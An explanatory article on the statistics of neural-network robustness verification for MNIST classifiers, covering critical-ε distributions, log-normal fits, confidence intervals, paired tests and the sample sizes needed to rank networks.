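| relu_6_200 | 98 / 98 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 868 |
| relu_6_100 | 96 / 98 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.065 | 0.063 | 829 |
| relu_9_100 | 96 / 95 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.064 | 0.057 | 851 |
| relu_3_50 | 97 / 98 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.058 | 0.052 | 418 |
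| relu_3_100 | 98 / 97 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 782 |
| net | 99 / 99 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 272 |
| net_256x2 | 99 / 100 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.034 | 86 |
| nn | 80 / 76 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 171 |

On average, relu_4_1024 withstands a change of about 19 grey levels out of 255 at every pixel, and nn withstands about 8. Accuracy does not predict robustness well here. On these images, net and net_256x2 make almost no mistakes, but only nn has a lower mean critical ε than they do.

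The lowest value is a poor summary of a network because it depends on a single image. For net_256x4 it is 0.001 on the training images and 0.011 on the test images. Adding images also can't raise it, so a larger sample tends to make every network look less robust.

A recorded value of 0.001 means that the smallest known counterexample lies at a radius of about 0.003, unless the search left a wider gap. That is less than one grey level, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, so no 8-bit file could contain the counterexample. The network is still very close to a mistake on that image, but an attacker who can only submit 8-bit images would need a larger change.

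### The order depends on the radius

On the first hundred training images, with misclassified ones left out, net and relu_4_1024 change places between the same two radii as in the per-class study:

| Network | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.012 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| net | 100% | 49% |
| relu_4_1024 | 93% | 66% |

The critical ε values of net are close together, with none below 0.013 and about half below 0.04. The values of relu_4_1024 are more spread out, with more very fragile images and more very robust ones. This evidence favors net for tiny perturbations and relu_4_1024 for larger ones.

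The tested radii did not include 0.012 or 0.04. An image with a recorded critical ε of 0.011 might not be robust at 0.012, so the safe choice is to count it as a failure. This doesn't affect net at 0.012, since all of its images are proved robust at 0.013.

The perfect score at 0.012 fell to 94.8% in the per-class study, which tested net on a larger sample. Bosman and colleagues had picked net for that study because of its high minimum here, and a network picked for an extreme result will usually have a less extreme one the next time.

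On the training images, relu_4_1024 and net_256x6 also swap rank, but at a larger radius. relu_4_1024 is more robust than net_256x6 at radii below 0.06 and less robust from 0.08 upwards. Their mean critical ε values, 0.073 and 0.071, do not show this difference.

### Do networks find the same images difficult?

Some images might be easy to attack on every network. To test this, Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by critical ε for each network and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of networks, using only images that both classify correctly. A correlation of 1 would mean that both networks rank the images in the same order.

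The average similarity between pairs of networks was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. The most similar pair on training images was relu_6_100 and relu_6_200, at 0.82. The least similar pair on both sets was net and relu_4_1024, at 0.18 on training images and 0.13 on test images, so knowing which digits are fragile for net is little help in predicting which are fragile for relu_4_1024. Even when two networks are both easy to fool on an image, they may assign different wrong labels to their counterexamples.

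The correlation was lower on test images than on training images for 61 of the 66 pairs. The study's text reports only one exception, but its figures show five. For relu_3_50 and relu_9_200, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.27, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance, even allowing for the pair having been picked from 66. The study suggests that training makes networks similarly robust on the images they all learned from.

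Another possible explanation is the choice of images. The first hundred test images contain only students' digits, while the training set also includes neater digits written by census employees. If neat digits are more robust for every network, a mixed sample will produce higher correlations. The 66 comparisons alone can't show whether this is the cause, because they all use the same two small sets of images and would all be affected together.

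### Do the values follow a log-normal distribution?

A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Log-normal values are all positive, and most are fairly small, with a long tail of larger ones. If critical ε values followed this pattern, a researcher could estimate the distribution's two parameters from a few images and calculate the robust accuracy at any radius, saving thousands of CPU hours.

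In their abstract, Bosman and colleagues report support for the log-normal hypothesis for 11 of the 12 networks, all except net_256x4. The evidence is again a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which here compares the cumulative curve of the critical ε values with a log-normal curve. At the 5% level, with n images, the usual test rejects the log-normal curve if the largest gap between the two is more than about

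1.36 / √n

For 100 images this is 0.136, or nearly 14 percentage points. The test supports the log-normal shape only in that it found no gap this large, and other shapes could pass too.

For net_256x6, the test with 100 images would often accept both a log-normal and a normal distribution. The network's critical ε values on training images have a mean of 0.071 and a standard deviation of 0.035, and the log-normal and normal curves with these values are never more than about 9 points apart. This matters because Bosman and colleagues present their result as contradicting a 2023 report by J. Liu and colleagues that the distributions for some networks looked normal.

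The one rejection is weak evidence too. If all twelve distributions were exactly log-normal, independent tests at the 5% level would reject at least one of them about 46% of the time.

#### Were the parameters fitted to the same data?

The threshold of 1.36 / √n is valid only if the log-normal curve was fixed before anyone looked at the data. A curve fitted to the same images will lie closer to them than the true curve does, so the test needs a lower threshold. For a normal curve fitted to the data, or a log-normal one fitted to the logarithms, the threshold is about 0.89 / √n, or 9 percentage points for 100 images. Hubert Lilliefors published this correction in 1967.

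The study doesn't say how it set the parameters for the test. It probably fitted them to the same 100 images, because its plots show log-normal curves fitted that way and no theory supplies the parameters in advance. If it then used the usual threshold, a gap of between 9 and 14 points would have passed when it should have led to a rejection. We can't tell how many of the 11 networks this affects without the size of each gap.

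#### What happened with 400 images

For five of the networks, the authors also measured 400 further training images. They first compared the new values with the original ones:

| Network | Mean ε*, 100 images | Mean ε*, 400 images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| relu_9_200 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.716 |
| net_256x4 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.640 |
| net_256x6 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.995 |
| nn | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.81 |
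| net_256x2 | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.296 |

None of the differences is significant, so the first hundred training images do not look unusual. But because the smaller sample limits precision, the comparison could only detect a gap of about 15 points or more.

With 400 images, the test rejected the log-normal shape it had accepted with 100. Bosman and colleagues attribute this to the test, which they say becomes "overly conservative" for large samples, especially with discrete data. But a conservative test rejects too rarely, so that would not explain a rejection. Tests detect smaller departures in larger samples, and the usual threshold for rejection falls from 13.6 points at 100 images to 6.8 at 400. Most likely, the distributions are not exactly log-normal and 100 images were too few to detect it.

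Their point about discrete data is stronger. The search rounds every critical ε down to the lower end of a 0.002-wide step. For net_256x2, one step near the peak contains about 6% of the images, so rounding alone can create a gap almost as large as the threshold. Fitting the curve to the rounded values removes roughly half of this gap. A cleaner test would compare the curves only at the radii the search used, where rounding has no effect.

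#### The most fragile images

The log-normal shape fits worst at the lower end, where the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is least sensitive. One image in a hundred moves the cumulative curve by only one percentage point, however extreme its value.

The lowest critical ε recorded for net_256x6 on the 97 training images is 0.001, although a log-normal curve with that network's mean and standard deviation would put fewer than one image in a billion below 0.003. Fitting the curve to the logarithms of the values, which lets the extreme value widen it, raises that share to only about one in a million.

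There are likely to be more of these images than a log-normal curve allows, because each network misclassifies some digits and handwriting varies gradually. For every digit that a network narrowly misclassifies, there should be similar ones that it narrowly gets right, and these have a critical ε close to zero. A log-normal curve puts almost no probability near zero, so it may describe the middle of the distribution well and still badly underestimate the number of very fragile images, which matter most for safety.

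*Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Kielhöfer, 2024) supports this with more images, about 1,000 for each of three networks. Kielhöfer concluded that the distribution is close to log-normal but not log-normal. For each network, he made 100 estimates of the radius below which 5% of the critical ε values lie, each using about 30 images and assuming a log-normal distribution. His 95% intervals overlapped a reference interval, calculated from all the images without that assumption, 95 times for net, 81 for net_256x4 and 86 for relu_4_1024. If the assumption were right, at least about 95 overlaps would be expected for each network. Part of the shortfall may come from his procedure, which could stop early when its numerical probabilities fell to zero.

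In 2025 Kielhöfer and colleagues reported better agreement for the same three networks with a different log-normal method. However, overlap with the reference is a mild requirement, and it tests the curve only around the 5% point, not at the few images far below it.

### Are networks equally robust on training and test images?

The study's other main claim, that robustness does not differ significantly between training and test images, rests on the same kind of test. For two samples of n and m images, the threshold at the 5% level is about

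1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

For 100 images in each set, this gives the 19 points mentioned earlier. If a network were robust at 0.04 on 66% of its training images and 48% of its test images, the difference would not be statistically significant.

The mean critical ε may be slightly lower on test images than on training images. It is lower for ten of the twelve networks and the same for the other two. The average drop is 0.004, or about 7%. This pattern would be convincing if the twelve results were independent, but the networks were all tested on nearly the same images, so the hundred test images may just be slightly harder than the hundred training images.

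One hundred images per set can't show whether a difference of this size is real. If critical ε has a standard deviation of 0.035, the standard error of the difference between two means of 100 images is

0.035 × √(2 / 100) ≈ 0.005

which is slightly more than the average drop. To detect a true difference of 0.005 four times out of five, a researcher would need about 770 images in each set.

The per-class study found a significant difference for net. For single digits, Bosman and colleagues found significant differences between training and test images in 7 of 30 comparisons across three networks, when chance alone would produce one or two. A researcher who measures only training images may therefore overestimate robustness, though any difference is probably small for these networks.

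### After adversarial training

For the final comparison on these architectures, Bosman and colleagues retrained nn and relu_4_1024, the networks with the lowest and highest median critical ε. They used FGSM with a perturbation of 0.2 and PGD, a stronger, multi-step attack, with a perturbation of 0.3. The fifth column gives the share of searches that ended with a wider gap because of time-outs or errors.

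| Network and training | Mean ε*, training | Mean ε*, test | Test accuracy | Wider gap | Log-normal shape rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nn, ordinary | 0.030 | 0.027 | 75.7% | 5% | no |
| nn, FGSM | 0.188 | 0.174 | 91.0% | 31% | on both sets |
| nn, PGD | 0.270 | 0.268 | 80.2% | 35% | on both sets |
| relu_4_1024, ordinary | 0.073 | 0.068 | 94.1% | 19% | no |
| relu_4_1024, FGSM | 0.244 | 0.223 | 97.8% | 36% | on both sets |
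| relu_4_1024, PGD | 0.290 | 0.290 | 78.2% | 31% | on test images |

Adversarial training raised the mean critical ε at least threefold, far more than any difference between the twelve original networks. PGD gave the highest values, but it lowered relu_4_1024's accuracy by about 16 points. Adversarial training also made the networks harder to verify. For nn, time-outs rose from 3 to 209 with FGSM and to 178 with PGD.

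Most of these distributions are not log-normal, even by the lenient test on about 100 images. A likely reason is that training against a fixed perturbation pushes the limits of many images towards that radius. The means after PGD training, 0.270 and 0.290, are just below the 0.3 used in training. Values that pile up just below a fixed radius leave a tail on the left, while the long tail of a log-normal curve is on the right.

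The study's two lists give different test means for the ordinary networks, as well as different numbers of images for nn. The table above uses the means from the main list of the twelve networks. The second list, which compares training methods, gives nn a mean of 0.031 instead of 0.027, and relu_4_1024 a mean of 0.073 over 93 test images instead of 0.068 over 97. The second list's figures nearly match the results for the training images, so it may report those results as test results by mistake. The effect of adversarial training is many times larger than these differences, so they hardly matter for that comparison. But the shares of searches with a wider gap for the ordinary networks, 5% and 19%, use the second list's image counts and may also describe training images.

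The log-normal shape doesn't hold for all ordinarily trained MNIST networks either. The test rejected it for both ordinarily trained convolutional networks in the study, though more than three-quarters of those searches ended with a wider gap, so time-outs may have distorted the shape. The test did not reject it for a fully connected CIFAR-10 network after FGSM training, but it used only 18 training images and 17 test images. With so few images, the test rejects a log-normal curve only if the data differ from it by about a third of the whole scale.

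## How far off can a robust accuracy from 100 images be?

Suppose a network is robust at some radius on 95% of all the digits people might write. A researcher who draws 100 of these digits at random and runs a perfect verifier has less than a one in five chance of measuring exactly 95%. About one sample in eight gives 98% or more, and about one in sixteen gives 91% or less.

The typical size of this error follows from a short calculation. Give each image a score of 1 if the network is robust on it and 0 if not. If the true robust accuracy is p, the score of a random image has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the measured robust accuracy is

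SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a true robust accuracy of 95% and a sample of 100 images, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. The error is largest, at 5 points, when the true robust accuracy is 50%. Halving the error takes four times as many images.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the same reasoning to language models. He treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set, and recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score. A language model may also answer the same question differently on a second try, and repeating the question reduces that part of the error. A network is either robust on an image or not, so the error in its robust accuracy can only be reduced by testing more images.

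### An interval for one network

The textbook 95% interval is the measured value plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 88.0% to 98.0% for 93 robust images out of 100. This interval is unreliable when the sample is small or the score is close to 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The textbook interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

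The interval is less reliable for a robust network. If the true robust accuracy is 95%, the interval from 100 images contains it only 88% of the time, based on binomial probabilities. A lucky sample with 98 robust images gives an estimate that is too high and a standard error that is too small. The resulting interval, 95.3% to 100.7%, misses the true value and includes impossible values above 100%.

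Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 avoids this by using the standard error that each possible true value would produce. It keeps every p for which the measured value p̂ is within 1.96 standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p. With z = 1.96, its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

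For 93 robust images out of 100, this becomes

(0.9492 ± 0.0536) / 1.0384

or 86.3% to 96.6%. The interval extends further down than up because a network with a true value of 86% produces more variable samples than one with 97%. When the true value is 95%, the Wilson interval from 100 images contains it 96.6% of the time.

Bosman and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 93% for relu_4_1024 at ε = 0.012. This is a percentage of 93 correctly classified images, which gives nearly the same interval. Their paper gives no intervals for its robust accuracies.

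The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is usually wider than necessary. For 93 out of 100, it runs from 86.1% to 97.1%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. Standard software calculates all three in a fraction of a second, which is negligible compared with the time verification takes.

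### When every image passes

If a network is robust on all 100 images, the textbook interval has zero width, as if the network could never fail. A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate q could be without making a perfect score very unlikely. The chance of 100 passes in a row is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰, and setting it to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of images gives nearly the same answer, so a bound of 1% takes about 300 images without a single failure. (The two-sided Wilson interval is slightly more cautious and allows 3.7% for 100 images.)

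That net is robust at ε = 0.012 on all 99 training images it classifies correctly, but its failure rate could still be 3.0%. Its lowest critical ε on the test images is 0.005, so at least one of those 99 test images almost certainly fails at 0.012. One failure in 99 is compatible with no failures in another sample of the same size.

### Comparing two networks

On the first hundred training images, relu_4_1024 has a robust accuracy of 66% at ε = 0.04 and net has 49%. The shares refer to 93 and 99 images. If the two samples were independent, the variances of the two estimates would add up, and the standard error of the difference would be

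√(0.66 × 0.34 / 93 + 0.49 × 0.51 / 99) ≈ 0.070

The 95% interval for the 17-point difference is therefore about 3 to 31 points. relu_4_1024 is probably ahead, but its lead could be small or large.

Checking whether the two networks' separate intervals overlap is a stricter test. Here the Wilson intervals, 56% to 75% and 39% to 59%, overlap even though the interval for the difference excludes zero. Kielhöfer and colleagues use overlap to compare their quantile estimates, so they sometimes leave a comparison undecided when a direct test of the difference would settle it.

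The same formula tells a researcher how many images to verify. To limit false alarms to 5% and detect a true difference between p₁ and p₂ 80% of the time (a power of 80%), each network needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

images, if the samples are independent. For 95% and 93%, this is

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200

| True robust accuracies | Images needed per network |
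|---|---|
| 95% and 94% | 8,200 |
| 95% and 93% | 2,200 |
| 95% and 90% | 430 |
| 95% and 85% | 140 |
| 66% and 49% | 130 |

With 100 images per network, the test would detect the difference between robust accuracies of 95% and 93% about 9% of the time. The less robust network would score higher in nearly a quarter of such comparisons.

Verifying 2,200 images may be feasible at a single small radius. In the comparison by König and colleagues, β-CROWN needed about one second for each MNIST instance it solved at ε = 0.012, and at that rate 2,200 images would take less than an hour per network. Finding the critical ε of every image would take much longer, 7,700 CPU hours at three and a half CPU hours per search.

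### Using the same images for both networks

These calculations ignore that researchers usually test both networks on the same images. Some digits are hard for every network, and a sample that happens to contain many of them lowers both scores. Comparing the networks image by image removes this shared error.

In this invented example, networks A and B both classify the same 100 images correctly:

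| | B robust | B not robust |
|---|---|---|
| A robust | 86 | 8 |
| A not robust | 1 | 5 |

Network A is robust on 94 of the 100 images and network B on 87. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the difference is 7 points with an interval from −1 to 15, so it could easily be due to chance.

McNemar's test uses only the nine images on which the networks differ. If the networks are equally robust, each of these images is as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, is

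2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹ ≈ 3.9%

which is below the usual 5% threshold. The paired interval for the difference is also narrower, from about 1 to 13 points.

The gain from pairing depends on the five images on which both networks fail. Suppose A still fails on 6 images and B on 13, with no image in common. The networks then differ on 19 images, 13 to 6 in A's favour, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance 17% of the time. Pairing doesn't help here, as the standard error is 4.3 points, slightly larger than the 4.1 for independent samples.

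Miller gives the general relation, where r is the correlation between the two networks' results on the same images:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Pairing would help much more for some MNIST networks than for others. For critical ε on training images, the rank correlation is 0.82 between relu_6_100 and relu_6_200 but only 0.18 between net and relu_4_1024. The correlation between "robust" and "not robust" verdicts is normally lower, because a verdict shows only whether an image's critical ε is above or below the radius. If each network is robust on half the images and the critical ε values have a joint normal distribution after rescaling, the verdict correlations are about 0.63 and 0.12. Pairing would then reduce the number of images needed by about 63% for the first pair of networks and 12% for the second.

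For robust accuracies of 95% and 93%, the number of images required could fall from 2,200 to about 400 if the weaker network failed on every image the stronger one fails on. If the two networks' failures were unrelated, it would stay at 2,200.

A paired test also needs at least six disagreements to reach significance at the 5% level, because five that all favour the same network have a two-sided probability of 6.25%. This matters at ε = 0.012, where most of these networks fail on only a few images in a hundred. With so few disagreements, the common approximation for McNemar's test can overstate significance. Yadav and Bottou use it to conclude that four extra errors among 10,000 digits are enough to call one classifier worse than another. But if two classifiers are equally good, four disagreements will all go against a given one with probability 1/16, or 6.25%, so even their one-sided test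 should require five.

Pairing can be very powerful when the classifiers disagree on more images. In another example from Yadav and Bottou, one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. The first alone gets 40 digits wrong, and the second alone gets 10 wrong. The ordinary intervals for the two error rates overlap, but a split as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur by chance only about once in 40,000 tests. When Yadav and Bottou tested classifiers on the recovered MNIST digits in 2019, the error rates changed slightly but the order of the classifiers largely held. They attribute this to comparing the classifiers on the same digits.

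Total scores aren't enough for a paired test, because they don't show which images each network failed on. Bosman and colleagues put their data on GitHub, so others can run paired tests on the twelve MNIST networks.

### Twelve networks make 66 pairs

Ranking twelve networks involves 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 comparisons. If all twelve were equally robust, a researcher using the 5% threshold should expect about three false differences.

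For twelve equally robust networks with normally distributed errors, the chance of at least one false difference among the 66 tests is about 72%. If the tests were independent, it would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁶, or 97%, but each network appears in eleven pairs, so a lucky score for one network affects eleven tests.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 66 pairs, each test must be significant at the 0.076% level, so a difference must exceed 3.37 standard errors instead of 1.96. The 17-point lead of relu_4_1024 over net at ε = 0.04 is only 2.4 standard errors, so it falls short if someone picked the pair after looking at all twelve results. The per-class study provides much better evidence because it has about ten times as many images and a lead of 31.5 points, more than 14 standard errors.

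With the correction, separating 95% from 93% takes about 5,000 independent images per network instead of 2,200. A researcher who cares about only one pair of networks can avoid this increase by naming the pair before seeing any results.

Picking out one impressive score causes the same problem. The perfect result of net at ε = 0.012 attracts attention because it is the best of twelve. For a set of bounds that all hold with 95% confidence, each one has to hold with about 99.6%:

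(1 − q)⁹⁹ = 0.05 / 12, so q ≈ 5.4%

In the per-class study, net failed on 5.2% of the images at this radius, well above the 3.0% bound for a single network but just below the corrected bound. Chance may not fully explain this failure rate, since the study also found that the robustness of net differs between training and test images.

### Errors that an interval doesn't include

All these intervals assume the images are a random sample of the digits the claim is about. The first hundred images in a file are a fixed subset, and if they differ from the rest, the result is biased. Verifying more images from the same part of the file doesn't remove the bias.

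Suppose a network is robust on 90% of the students' digits in the test set and 96% of the census employees' digits. Each group wrote half of the images, so the network's robust accuracy on the whole test set is 93%. The first 100 images, all by students, would typically give 90% with a margin of about 6 points, which includes 93%. The first 1,000, also all by students, would typically give 90% with a margin of about 2 points, which excludes 93%. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of robust accuracy on the students' digits, but not on the whole test set.

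A random draw from the whole test set would fix this problem. If the sample has equal numbers of each digit, the researcher should also weight the results by how often each digit occurs.

The first hundred training images have a different weakness. At the start of the training set, students' digits in random order alternate with census employees' digits in their original order, grouped by writer. Yadav and Bottou therefore warn that one person probably wrote about half of any run of consecutive training images. If that person's handwriting is unusually easy or hard for a network, about half of the 100 results will tend to go the same way.

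Miller describes a correction for such groups that adds up how strongly the results within each group agree. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, it tripled the standard error. No one has published the corresponding figure for MNIST writers, but even a weak correlation of 0.05 between the 50 images by one person would raise the standard error of a 93% score from 2.6 to 3.8 points. The sample would then give only about as much precision as 45 independent images. The 400 extra training images that Bosman and colleagues measured gave similar mean critical ε values for five networks, which shows no sign of a large effect.

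Unresolved instances add to the uncertainty. Suppose a verifier proves 90 of 100 images robust, finds counterexamples for 4 and leaves 6 unresolved. Between 90 and 96 of the images are then robust, so a cautious interval runs from the lower confidence limit for 90 to the upper limit for 96, which gives 82.6% to 98.4%.

Authors should therefore say which source of error their intervals describe. The author checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, already requires them to do this and to explain how they calculated the intervals. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, a 2026 paper, includes the checklist, with its warning against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. In verification, Kielhöfer and colleagues calculated confidence intervals in 2025, but for the robustness margin rather than robust accuracy.

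### When no interval is needed

A claim about only the tested images has no sampling error. It is enough for checking whether two verifiers agree, or whether a new version of a tool reproduces an old result.

The same applies to a claim about the official test set if the verifier settles all 10,000 images. A random sample that covers much of the test set also gives a more precise estimate of the test-set figure than the usual formula suggests. The standard error shrinks by a factor of

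√((10,000 − n) / 9,999)

For 100 images this makes a difference of only 0.5%, but for 5,000 it reduces the error by 29%.

Tjeng and colleagues reported a 9.74% error at ε = 0.1 on the whole test set. This figure needs a margin of error, about 0.6 points, only when it is used to estimate the error on new digits from the same source.

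## How many images does it take to rank two networks?

In 2025, Kielhöfer and colleagues studied this question using critical ε values instead of verdicts at one fixed radius. They gave each network a single score, the robustness margin, and tested how many images it takes to tell two margins apart. They needed about 100 images with one method and at least 200 with another. Both numbers depend on the three networks they compared.

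### The robustness margin

To find a network's robustness margin, first choose an acceptable failure rate σ, usually 5%. The margin ε_σ is the radius at which the network fails on exactly that share of images:

P(ε* < ε_σ) = σ

The margin is the 5% quantile of the robustness distribution, so a network with a margin of 0.012 is robust at that radius on 95% of the images it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy instead measures how often a network fails at a fixed radius.

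Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that σ is easier to choose than ε, because many fields already work with an acceptable error rate. They also prefer the margin to the mean critical ε, which a few very robust images can raise without making the fragile ones any safer. But they note that a different σ could change which network ranks higher.

The margin excludes misclassified images, which can decide a comparison at σ = 5%. In the per-class study, relu_4_1024 misclassifies 65 of the 1,000 test images and net misclassifies 25. If these images were counted as having a critical ε of zero, relu_4_1024's margin would be zero, because more than 5% of its critical ε values would be zero, while net's margin would stay above zero. Kielhöfer and colleagues exclude these images and treat the two networks as equally robust.

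### An interval from the ranked values

The first estimator makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Sort the n critical ε values from lowest to highest, and let B be the number that lie below the true margin. Each image falls below it with probability σ, so B follows a binomial distribution with n trials. The l-th lowest value is below the margin if B is at least l, and the u-th lowest is above it if B is at most u − 1. The interval between these two values therefore contains the true margin with probability

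P(l ≤ B ≤ u − 1)

For a 95% interval, each end should be wrong at most 2.5% of the time. Kielhöfer and colleagues print this rule for choosing the ranks:

l = (2.5% quantile of B) + 1

u = (97.5% quantile of B) + 1

The upper rank is correct, but the lower rank is one too high, so the lower end is wrong at least 2.5% of the time instead of at most 2.5%. The table gives the resulting coverage for σ = 5%, calculated from the binomial distribution. The last column uses the corrected lower rank, and a rank of 0 means the interval starts at zero.

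| Images | Ranks from the printed rule | Chance of containing the true margin | Chance with the lower rank reduced by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 and 3 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 1 and 4 | 63% | 98% |
| 50 | 1 and 7 | 91% | 99% |
| 72 | 2 and 9 | 87% | 97% |
| 100 | 2 and 11 | 95% | 98% |
| 200 | 5 and 17 | 95% | 97% |
| 850 | 31 and 56 | 95% | 96% |

The printed rule does no harm at 100 images or more, but it fails badly on small samples. With 20 images, the chance that none of them falls below the true margin is

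0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

In that case even the lowest value is too high, so an interval that starts there can't contain the margin. A lower limit above zero needs enough images to make that case unlikely. For an error of at most 2.5%, 0.95ⁿ must be no more than 0.025, which takes 72 images. A margin at σ = 1% takes 368 images.

### An interval from a log-normal fit

The second estimator assumes that critical ε values are log-normally distributed. It fits that distribution to all the values and takes its 5% point.

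Take the natural logarithm of each critical ε. Let m be the mean of the n logarithms and s their standard deviation, calculated with n − 1. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution with true mean μ and true deviation τ, the logarithm of the margin is

q = μ − 1.645τ

Nobody knows μ and τ, but the distribution of the following ratio doesn't depend on them:

T = √n × (m − q) / s

Dividing the top and bottom by τ shows why. The top becomes a standard normal variable plus 1.645√n, and the bottom becomes the sample deviation of n standard normal values. Statisticians call the distribution of this ratio the noncentral t distribution, here with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality 1.645√n. If t₁ and t₂ are its 2.5% and 97.5% points, solving for q gives the 95% interval

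m − t₂ × s/√n ≤ q ≤ m − t₁ × s/√n

Raising e to the power of each end converts it back to a radius. For 100 images, t₁/√n is about 1.37 and t₂/√n about 1.99. Suppose the logarithms have a mean of −2.81, which corresponds to a critical ε of 0.06, and a standard deviation of 0.5. The interval for the margin then runs from

e^(−2.81 − 1.99 × 0.5) ≈ 0.022 to e^(−2.81 − 1.37 × 0.5) ≈ 0.030

A typical interval from ranks 2 and 11 would run from about 0.021 to 0.032 for the same distribution.

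The printed formulas for m and s in the 2025 paper use the critical ε values instead of their logarithms, which the text specifies. Without the logarithms, the example would give margins close to 1, which is the whole range from black to white, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formulas. The formula for s also divides by n instead of n − 1, which makes little difference with 100 images.

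If the log-normal assumption holds, the theoretical variance of the estimated log margin in large samples is about 2.35τ²/n with the log-normal fit and 4.47τ²/n with the ranked values, so the ranked values need about 1.9 times as many images for the same precision. At σ = 1% the ratio rises to about 3.8, but the result then depends even more on the lower end of the curve, where the log-normal shape fits worst.

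### The experiment and its results

Kielhöfer and colleagues used three of the twelve MNIST networks: net, net_256x4 and relu_4_1024. They already had critical ε values for about 1,000 images per network from the per-class study. For each sample size from 10 to 850, they drew that many values at random, with replacement, and calculated both intervals. They repeated this 1,000 times. One network counted as more robust than another only if their intervals didn't overlap.

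According to the paper's reference figures, net_256x4 differs in robustness from the other two networks, which are equally robust. With the log-normal fit, about 100 images were enough to identify the more robust network reliably. Using the ranked values took at least 200, as theory predicts. When there were too few images, both methods usually reported an overlap instead of picking the wrong network.

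The exception was the ranked-value method with fewer than 20 images, which often rated one of the two equally robust networks as more robust. With so few images, the width of its intervals varied from almost zero to about 0.04. If the lowest few values are close together by chance, the interval is very narrow and can easily fail to overlap the other network's interval.

The chance of a false winner is easy to calculate for two networks with identical distributions. With 10 images each, the printed rule uses the lowest and third-lowest values. The intervals are separate only if the three lowest of all 20 values belong to the same network, which happens with probability

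2 × (10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 21%

With 20 images per network, the method requires the four lowest values to all belong to one network, which has an 11% probability of happening by chance. With 100 images per network, the corresponding probability is 0.5%. The method is therefore looser than a normal 5% test at 20 images but much stricter at 100.

### How good was the reference figure?

The paper uses the ranked-value estimate from 850 images as the "ground truth" for each network. That estimate is an interval, from the 31st to the 56th lowest value. Similar intervals from an earlier study, Kielhöfer's 2024 thesis, give an idea of its width. He calculated them for the same networks from all the available images, about 1,000 for each network. The table also gives the lowest and highest of 100 intervals that he obtained with a different, log-normal method, using about 30 images for each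 interval.

| Network | Interval from about 1,000 images | Lowest from about 30 images | Highest from about 30 images | Computing time for all images, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| net | 0.009–0.017 | 0.002–0.008 | 0.015–0.025 | 4,049 |
| net_256x4 | 0.017–0.025 | 0.004–0.010 | 0.026–0.047 | 9,631 |
| relu_4_1024 | 0.007–0.015 | 0.001–0.008 | 0.021–0.037 | 10,792 |

Even thousands of hours of computing determined the margin of net only to within about 30%. Results from 30 images are far less reliable. For net_256x4, two unlucky draws gave intervals that don't overlap each other or the interval from 1,000 images.

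The 850 values also represent only about 560 different images, because drawing 850 times with replacement from a pool of about 950 picks some images more than once. The pool's own 5% quantile would have been a better reference, since it is the exact answer in an experiment that redraws from a fixed pool. The authors could have counted how often each interval contained it.

Their accuracy test was much easier to pass. For each sample size, they took the 2.5% quantile of the 1,000 lower limits and the 97.5% quantile of the 1,000 upper limits, then checked whether the wide band between them overlapped the reference interval. They call both estimators accurate from 10 images based on this test. With 10 images, though, an interval from the printed rank rule misses the true margin 61% of the time.

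The log-normal estimator needs a stricter test, because if the margins don't follow a log-normal distribution, the estimate has an error that more images don't remove. With 850 images, and log margins with a standard deviation of 0.5, its confidence interval extends only about 5% either side of the estimate. If the fitted curve puts the 5th percentile 10% too high, the interval will usually exclude the true value. A reference with an uncertainty of 30% can't reveal a 10% error.

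### Which network was ahead?

Kielhöfer's thesis ranks net_256x4 as the most robust network, while the 2025 paper ranks both net and relu_4_1024 above it.

For test images, other data support the thesis. In the per-class study, net fails on 5.2% of images at ε = 0.012, so its margin is close to 0.012. On the first 100 test images, Bosman and colleagues recorded no critical ε below 0.011 for net_256x4. If more than 5% of its values were below 0.011, the chance of finding none among its 99 correctly classified images would be under

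0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.6%

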